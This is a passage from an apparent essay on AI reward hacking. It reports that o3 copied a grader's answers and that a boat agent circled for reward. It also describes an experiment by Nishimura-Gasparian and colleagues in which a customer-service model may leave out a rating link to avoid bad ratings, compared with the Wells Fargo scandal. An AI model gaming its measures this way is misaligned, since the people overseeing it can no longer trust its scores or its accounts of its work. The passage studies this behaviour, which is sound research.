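The boat did circle, and o3 did copy the grader's answers, whatever either system knew. Premise 5 is therefore well supported for reward hacking, though how often it occurs depends heavily on the task and the model. The premise is much less well supported for deliberate, long-term deception, the kind of behaviour that writers compare to Volkswagen's.

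Researchers no longer need the human stories to show that AI systems cheat on their measures, but the stories may still help them decide what to test. For example, in the customer-service setting that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its work. It can avoid bad ratings by leaving out the link, much as Wells Fargo employees could by altering customers' contact details. The researchers compared how often the model left out the link for a friendly customer and for an angry one. The Wells Fargo scandal could have suggested this experiment, but researchers would still have had to run it to find out what the model does.
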